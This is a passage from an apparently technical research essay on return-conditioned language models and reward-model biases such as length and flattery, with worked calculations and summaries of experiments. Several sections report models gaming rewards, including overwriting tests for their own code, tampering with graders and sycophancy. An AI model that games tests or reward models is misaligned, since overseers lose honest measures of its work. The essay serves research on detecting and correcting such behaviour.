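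In the earlier example of length bias, the score was substance plus length, and quality was substance minus half the square of length. Requesting a score of 2 from a perfectly trained model raised average quality from −0.50 to 0.25. A model that learned the right distribution of lengths for each label but nothing about substance would answer the same request with an average quality of −0.75, which is lower than the −0.50 it would average with no request.

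A developer could detect this failure fairly easily by scoring the model's outputs and comparing the average with the target. The average would be 1 instead of the requested 2, because the answers would be long but lack substance. The comparison would be less informative if the reward model scored answers almost entirely on length, since long answers alone would then reach the target.

Learning the wrong cue makes an existing exploit worse but doesn't necessarily create a new one. If someone also requests a score higher than any in the training data, a model that has learned to add 50 words for each extra point might keep adding words and write answers more padded than any the reward model scored.

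### Feeding high-scoring outputs back into training

A return-conditioned model can learn exploits that its original dataset lacks if it is trained in a loop of generating, scoring and retraining. If the model happens to produce a new exploit, the reward model scores it and the next round of training can include it. *Quark* and the other loops described earlier work this way.

Marks nevertheless argued that such loops might keep some of the safety of training on fixed data. The proposal builds on the online Decision Transformer, which first learns from recorded behaviour and then adds its own runs to its training data. Marks preferred to set the target at a percentile of recent scores, such as the 95th, which makes the agent a quantilizer whose base distribution changes over time. New behaviour should spread gradually because the model at first assigns it a low probability, and people could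 give negative feedback before it becomes common.

A commenter replied that the change could be immediate. A capable model learns how its environment works, so one example could be enough to change its strategy, much as a rat that understands a maze goes straight to the food's new location after finding it once. If scores had always been around 100 and one run then earned 10,000, the model could update what it treats as a high score and target 10,000 from then on.

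Marks answered that the training procedure would not produce a model that uses the exploit every time. Suppose the model trains on its latest 10,000 runs and one of them contains the exploit. The top 5% is 500 runs, and 499 of them are normal. A model that always used the exploit would predict those 499 runs very badly. The target also comes from the stored runs, not from the model's own estimate of what counts as a high score. And training teaches the model to behave like past runs with a given score, not to obtain that score by any means.

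This is a good answer for a single round of training, but the exploit can spread quickly in later rounds. We can estimate how quickly by assuming that the model learns perfectly, the exploit always lands in the top 5%, and each round replaces all the stored runs with 10,000 new ones.

| Round | Share of new runs with the exploit | Expected number in a check of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
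| 2 | 4% | 4 |
| 3 | 80% | 80 |
| 4 | 100% | 100 |

The exploit's share of runs grows twentyfold each round until it nears its limit. Someone who inspects 100 runs per round would probably miss the exploit in the first round, could notice it in the second, and would find it dominant in the third. Replacing only a small part of the stored runs at a time would slow this growth and leave more time to intervene.

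Marks also suggested always keeping a fixed proportion of the original human data, for example half. In the calculation, keeping half reduces the exploit's growth from twentyfold to tenfold per round, which delays its spread only a little. If a share h of the data remains original and contains no exploit, and the target is the top q, growth per round is (1 − h)/q. With a top-5% target, original data would have to make up more than 95% of the total to stop the spread.

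The choice of target matters more. If the loop requested the highest score ever seen, a single extreme run would be the only example of what to do, and a model that learned from it could switch to that run's behavior at once. The commenter's warning applies much better to that design than to a percentile target.

According to another reply, these loops can search because they get new information from the environment or, for text, from the reward model. If a model trains on its own samples without selection or new scores, the updates cancel out on average. Russo adds that repeated success conditioning doesn't force exploration, so it can get stuck. A loop will miss an exploit that the model never produces, even by accident, so a weak form of the support argument still holds.

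Marks proposed testing this by training a summarizer in such a loop against a frozen reward model, to see how suddenly overoptimization appears. Abadal Lloret and colleagues later ran a fairly similar loop on Reddit posts. Proxy scores rose, but there was little sign that the summaries improved. They did not track individual exploits from round to round, so their experiment can't show whether exploits spread gradually or suddenly.

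### Learning about exploits from documents

A language model's pretraining data can also include papers that describe how reward models favour long or flattering answers. The model might therefore learn what a scorer overrates without training on any scored examples of it.

Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested whether descriptions of reward hacking alone can change a model's behaviour. They generated two sets of documents that discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. One set described a fictional world where Anthropic's model Claude often games its rewards, and the other a world where it never does. They continued pretraining several models on one set or the other, using next-token prediction with no reward. They then gave the models tasks designed to elicit cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone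 with known faults.

| Model | Before the documents | After documents describing frequent gaming | After documents describing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the main series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The percentages are the shares of responses that gamed the task. The pattern did not hold for the second-largest model in the series, which did not game tasks more often after reading that Claude games them.

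The next stage of reinforcement learning rewarded only answer format, so it put no pressure on the models to cheat. The Haiku model trained on documents about frequent gaming was also more sycophantic about politics than the model trained without documents. It tried to overwrite the tests for its own code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents. More realistic training removed the increase in test overwriting. Its effect on sycophancy varied, and after supervised training on a production dataset, the documents made no significant difference.

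These results show that documents describing an exploit can make a model use it more often, even without examples or reward pressure. They are weaker evidence that documents can teach a model a new exploit, because flattery and exaggeration are common in ordinary text. Each set of documents was also large, at 92 million tokens or more.

An informal experiment with specific exploits had a different outcome. The *Research note on negated reward hacking* trained a Qwen model on documents that described tricks for passing programming tests, such as ending the program before the tests run. It then used reinforcement learning on flawed coding problems to create pressure to cheat. Models trained on the documents cheated more than models that weren't, even when the documents included warnings that their content was false. But they mostly wrote the expected test answers into their code instead of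 using the described tricks. With only two runs per group, this is slight evidence that training on descriptions of cheating can encourage a model to cheat without determining which method it uses.

Training a model on demonstrations of some exploits can also lead it to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. It trained models on examples of some types through supervised fine-tuning, with no reward. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models then used the remaining types more often. Qwen 3 models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

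*Countdown-Code* reports that reward hacking can emerge when as little as 1% of the supervised data contains it. Its models had mathematical problems to solve and could tamper with the test that graded their answers. If only 20% of all examples passed the test, the 1% that contained hacks would make up 5% of the examples labelled as successes.

None of these experiments used score labels, but the Qwen 3 result suggests that a high target score could work like the explicit request to find exploits, especially if the prompt names the reward model and the pretraining data describes its flaws. An arbitrary token for the top bin would give the model less to connect with what it has read. To test this, researchers could train a model on documents about an invented bias, such as a reward model overrating answers that end in a proverb, and remove every such answer from the scored data. If the trained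 model then wrote more proverbs after high labels than after low ones, it would have reached an exploit that its scored examples did not contain.

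## Can a model be asked for quality without the reward model's bias?

A high score reflects quality and whatever else the reward model favours. A return-conditioned model can take other labels besides the score, so a user might request a high score and a particular length. Developers can also correct the scores before attaching them to the data. Both approaches work only against a bias that someone has identified. Requesting a less extreme score gives some protection against unidentified biases too, but it can lower quality a lot.

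### Requesting a score and a length together

If every training answer carries a length label as well as a score, the model learns the joint distribution of answers, scores and lengths. Write L(y) for the length of an answer y. A request for a score of at least t and a length of l then gives

p(y | r ≥ t, L = l) = p(y) · 1[r(y) ≥ t] · 1[L(y) = l] / P(r ≥ t, L = l).

Every answer now has the requested length, so raising t can't make the answers longer. For any other trait g, the covariance identity still holds among the answers of that length:

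change in g = Cov(g, 1[r ≥ t] | L = l) / P(r ≥ t | L = l).

The benefit can be large. In the earlier length example, asking for a top-tenth answer gave an average quality of 0.18. If the user also fixes the length at its ideal value, the top tenth of answers at that length average 1.75.

Other biases remain, and they can get worse. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 answers to one prompt, half of them short and half long. In each half, 40% of the answers are accurate and 20% flatter the user. The reward model gives 160 of the 1,000 a high score:

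| Answers | Total | High-scoring | Accurate, among the high-scoring | Flattering, among the high-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 500 | 40 | 28 (70%) | 18 (45%) |
| Long | 500 | 120 | 72 (60%) | 42 (35%) |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 100 (62.5%) | 60 (37.5%) |

A user who requests only a high score gets a long answer 75% of the time. Requesting a short answer with a high score removes the padding and raises accuracy from 62.5% to 70%, but it also raises flattery from 37.5% to 45%. A short answer gets no bonus for length, so it needs more of the other features that raise the score, such as flattery, to reach the threshold.

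Part of this increase comes from stricter selection, since only 8% of the short answers score high, compared with 24% of the long ones. But flattery can also increase when the same fraction of answers is selected. Suppose the score is the sum of quality, length and flattery, all independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The top tenth of all answers by score average 1.01 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, while the top tenth of answers of a given length average 1.24 above it on both quality and flattery.

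SteerLM's verbosity attribute and MIRO's seven separate scores already allow requests of this kind. In practice, rare combinations limit this approach. Only 4% of the answers in the table are both short and high-scoring, so the model has few examples to learn from. Peysakhovich and Berman's molecule generator did worst on combinations that were rare in its training data.

### The bias needs a name and a measurement

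Unlike length, which a program can count, sycophancy has to be judged, and two reasonable measures of it can disagree. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an analysis of 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a conflict online and whom Reddit users had all judged to be at fault. One measure of sycophancy was whether a language model judge classed the answer as endorsing the person's behaviour. The other was whether the model that wrote the answer gave a verdict of "not at fault" when asked separately. The two measures agreed on only 72% of the answers. Answers classed as endorsing the behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, while the verdicts had no reliable relationship with length.

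Even a fairly good label doesn't remove all of the bias. In the earlier flattery example, 50 of the 200 flattering answers reached the top tenth, as did 50 of the 800 others. Suppose a judge recognizes 140 of the 200 flattering answers and misses 60. The top-tenth answers labeled "not flattering" then include 15 of the missed ones and the same 50 others. A user who requests a top-tenth answer with that label therefore gets flattery 23% of the time, which is much less than the 50% without the label but still above the base rate of 20%.

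Some biases are so hard to anticipate that nobody would add a label for them before discovering them. *Reward Bias Substitution* audited a recent open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on answers rewritten without changing their length. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong language model judge marked down. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

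### Correcting the scores before labelling the data

Developers can instead remove a known bias from the scores before ranking and labeling the answers as usual. Users then only need to request a high score. Researchers have tested such corrections on answer ranking, best-of-n sampling, DPO and PPO, but those who developed the three methods below have not published tests on return-conditioned models.

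The simplest correction needs no retraining. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. The method estimates the bonus from the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the nearest lengths the most weight, and subtracts it. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one CPU. Across 33 reward models tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with a simple length penalty, the correction raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points.

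Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. Length-controlled win rates were about 7 to 10 points higher than with the original scores. This is encouraging for return conditioning because DPO, like return conditioning, learned from a fixed set of answers that a reward model had scored in advance.

The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. Where longer answers are better, it subtracts reward that reflects their quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two other length corrections more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

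Pooling answers to different prompts causes another problem. Suppose answers to easy questions average 50 words and score 5, while answers to hard questions average 500 words and score 1. Long answers then score lower in the pooled data, even if length has no effect on the scores of answers to the same question. The correction would add points for length, creating a bias toward long answers that the original scores didn't have.

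*Reward Bias Substitution* retests the calibration with five reward models, each choosing among 64 answers per prompt. On general instructions, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size among answers to the same prompt rose from 0.10 to 0.12. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, this within-prompt average rose from 0.08 to 0.10, and all five corrected reward models favoured longer answers. With one of them, the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A correction by Fein and colleagues, which compares long and short answers to the same prompt, reduced the within-prompt average on GSM8K to 0.01. The labels for a return-conditioned model should rank answers within each prompt, so the correction should work within prompts too.

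In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) correct for length bias while training the reward model. They train a small network to predict the score from length alone, then train the reward model to agree with annotators while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction, and alternate between the two steps. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a fixed penalty per token would overcorrect long answers.

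With a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 57% to 66% on pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter answer, and fell from 81% to 74% where they had preferred the longer one. The average length of answers selected by best-of-8 sampling fell from 148 tokens to 125, and their length-controlled win rate against the starting model rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may genuinely prefer some longer answers.

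Both corrections target the average effect of length, which may not be enough for requests for very high scores. Suppose short and long answers are equally common, and their corrected scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 but standard deviations of 1 and 2, respectively. Length is then uncorrelated with the score, yet 98% of the answers that score above 3 are long. A developer could avoid this by ranking answers within each length group, so that "top tenth" means the top tenth of each group, but this requires many answers to each prompt.

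Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by an unwanted trait and penalize the reward model if the whole distribution of its scores differs between bins. They call the result a causal reward model, because the ideal is a score that would stay the same if only the trait changed. Equal distributions are necessary for this ideal but don't guarantee it.

In the sycophancy test of the causal reward model, a planted phrase, "Yes, you are right.", opened the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase on 93% of test prompts. The causal reward model reduced this to 63%, or to 20% when the penalty treated preferred and rejected answers separately. These reductions are large, but they are weak evidence about agreement with false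 beliefs, because a program can detect the phrase exactly and the users in these prompts had suggested the correct answer.

However, in a separate test on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the more effective version lowered average accuracy from 74% to 58% on reviews that mentioned the concept causing the bias. The other version raised it to 88%.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

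Removing the reward for length makes the other features that raise the score more important. *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) tests this effect in the GRPO runs mentioned earlier. These runs trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the Skywork reward model from the audit, subtracting λ points from the score for every 100 tokens. Each of the three settings of λ had four runs of 600 steps.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
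|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Calibration error is the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. At λ = 8, the changes in length, trivia accuracy, confidence and calibration error were statistically significant. At λ = 4, the effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to establish with four runs. Sycophancy, shown in the last row, did not change significantly.

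Stated confidence was therefore the only untargeted bias that clearly grew, and it rose by 4 points. Overconfidence grew much more, because trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. The proposed explanation is that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers and a length penalty discourages hedging. But the experiment didn't test whether this reward model scores confident answers higher than less confident ones of the same length, or whether the trained models refused more questions. There is stronger evidence that the length penalty did hidden damage than that the reward model's scoring of confidence caused it.

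Earlier work would often have missed such damage. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published corrections and finds that none was tested for enough other biases to rule out substitution of one bias for another.

The mechanism doesn't need an optimizer. The paper derives it for the ideal result of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which only reweights the base distribution. In the simplest case, the traits are jointly normal with variance 1, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Removing a length bonus of weight a then changes the average of another trait by

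−ρa/β,

where ρ is that trait's correlation with length in the base distribution and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Traits that tend to accompany short answers become more common, and traits that accompany long answers become less common.

The same assumptions also give the result of requesting a score in the top tenth. Suppose the score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. The table shows how far the requested answers lie above the base average, in standard deviations. Any correlation not listed in the table is zero.

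| Correlations in the base distribution | Confidence, before → after correction | Quality, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 → 1.24 | 1.01 → 1.24 |
| Length with confidence: +0.5 | 1.32 → 1.24 | 0.88 → 1.24 |
| Length with confidence: −0.5 | 0.62 → 1.24 | 1.24 → 1.24 |
| Length with confidence: −0.5; length with quality: +0.5 | 0.51 → 1.24 | 1.52 → 1.24 |

In the last row, the correction more than doubles the excess confidence and also lowers quality. Selection alone can produce this, so a return-conditioned model trained on the corrected scores would show it too. Confidence rises even when it is uncorrelated with length, because a request for the top tenth always selects a tenth of the answers, and after the correction that selection depends on the remaining features. At a fixed β, the reinforcement learning optimum would leave a trait uncorrelated with length unchanged.

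This is still only a calculation. The best-of-64 retest involved selection without training, but it didn't measure confidence or sycophancy.

Return conditioning makes substitution easier to catch before training. The paper proves that no test on a separate, fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, because the outcome depends on the base distribution. A developer about to train a return-conditioned model already has answers from that distribution, so they can measure how the correction changes the top bin's confidence, sycophancy and accuracy.

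### Asking for a moderate score

A moderate target limits how strongly a request can select for the reward model's biases, including unidentified ones. Like the novelty penalty that Yu and colleagues added to best-of-n sampling, it gains safety by relying less on the reward model. The quantilizer bound implies that this protection is strong against rare exploits but weak against common ones.

A more moderate target doesn't always improve the balance between quality and bias. In the normally distributed examples above, both rise in proportion to the strength of selection, so moving from the top hundredth to the top tenth reduces both by about a third. A moderate target gives better answers only if the harm eventually grows faster than the benefit, as in the length example. This seems to have happened with MIRO's aesthetic target, where outputs matched the prompt best at a target of 0.625.

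The next table gives the gain in average quality over the base distribution in two earlier examples. In the first, the reward model's error is independent of quality and varies as much as quality does. The second is the length example, with and without length fixed at its ideal value.

| Request | Independent error | Length bias | Length bias, length fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.30 |
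| Top sixth | 1.06 | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| Top tenth | 1.24 | 0.68 | 2.25 |
| Top hundredth | 1.88 | 0.33 | 3.17 |
| Top thousandth | 2.38 | −0.22 | 3.87 |

With length bias, requesting the top sixth is about best. But if the error is independent, requesting the top sixth instead of the top thousandth gives up more than half of the possible gain. For someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely, the top hundredth is the best of these five requests, with an average gain of 1.11. The last column shows how much more identifying the bias is worth, at least when it is the only one.

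Finding a good target for a real model requires running the test Gao and colleagues proposed, with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases. This takes fairly little compute, because a single return-conditioned model can be tested at every target without retraining.

A moderate request can also leave out the highest scores. If a bin runs from the 80th to the 95th percentile, an answer that the reward model wildly overrates scores above it, so a well-trained model would not produce that answer when asked for that bin. A request for the whole top fifth would include it. Leaving out the top 5% lowers average quality from 0.99 to 0.83 when the error is independent, but raises it from 0.20 to 0.22 in the length example.
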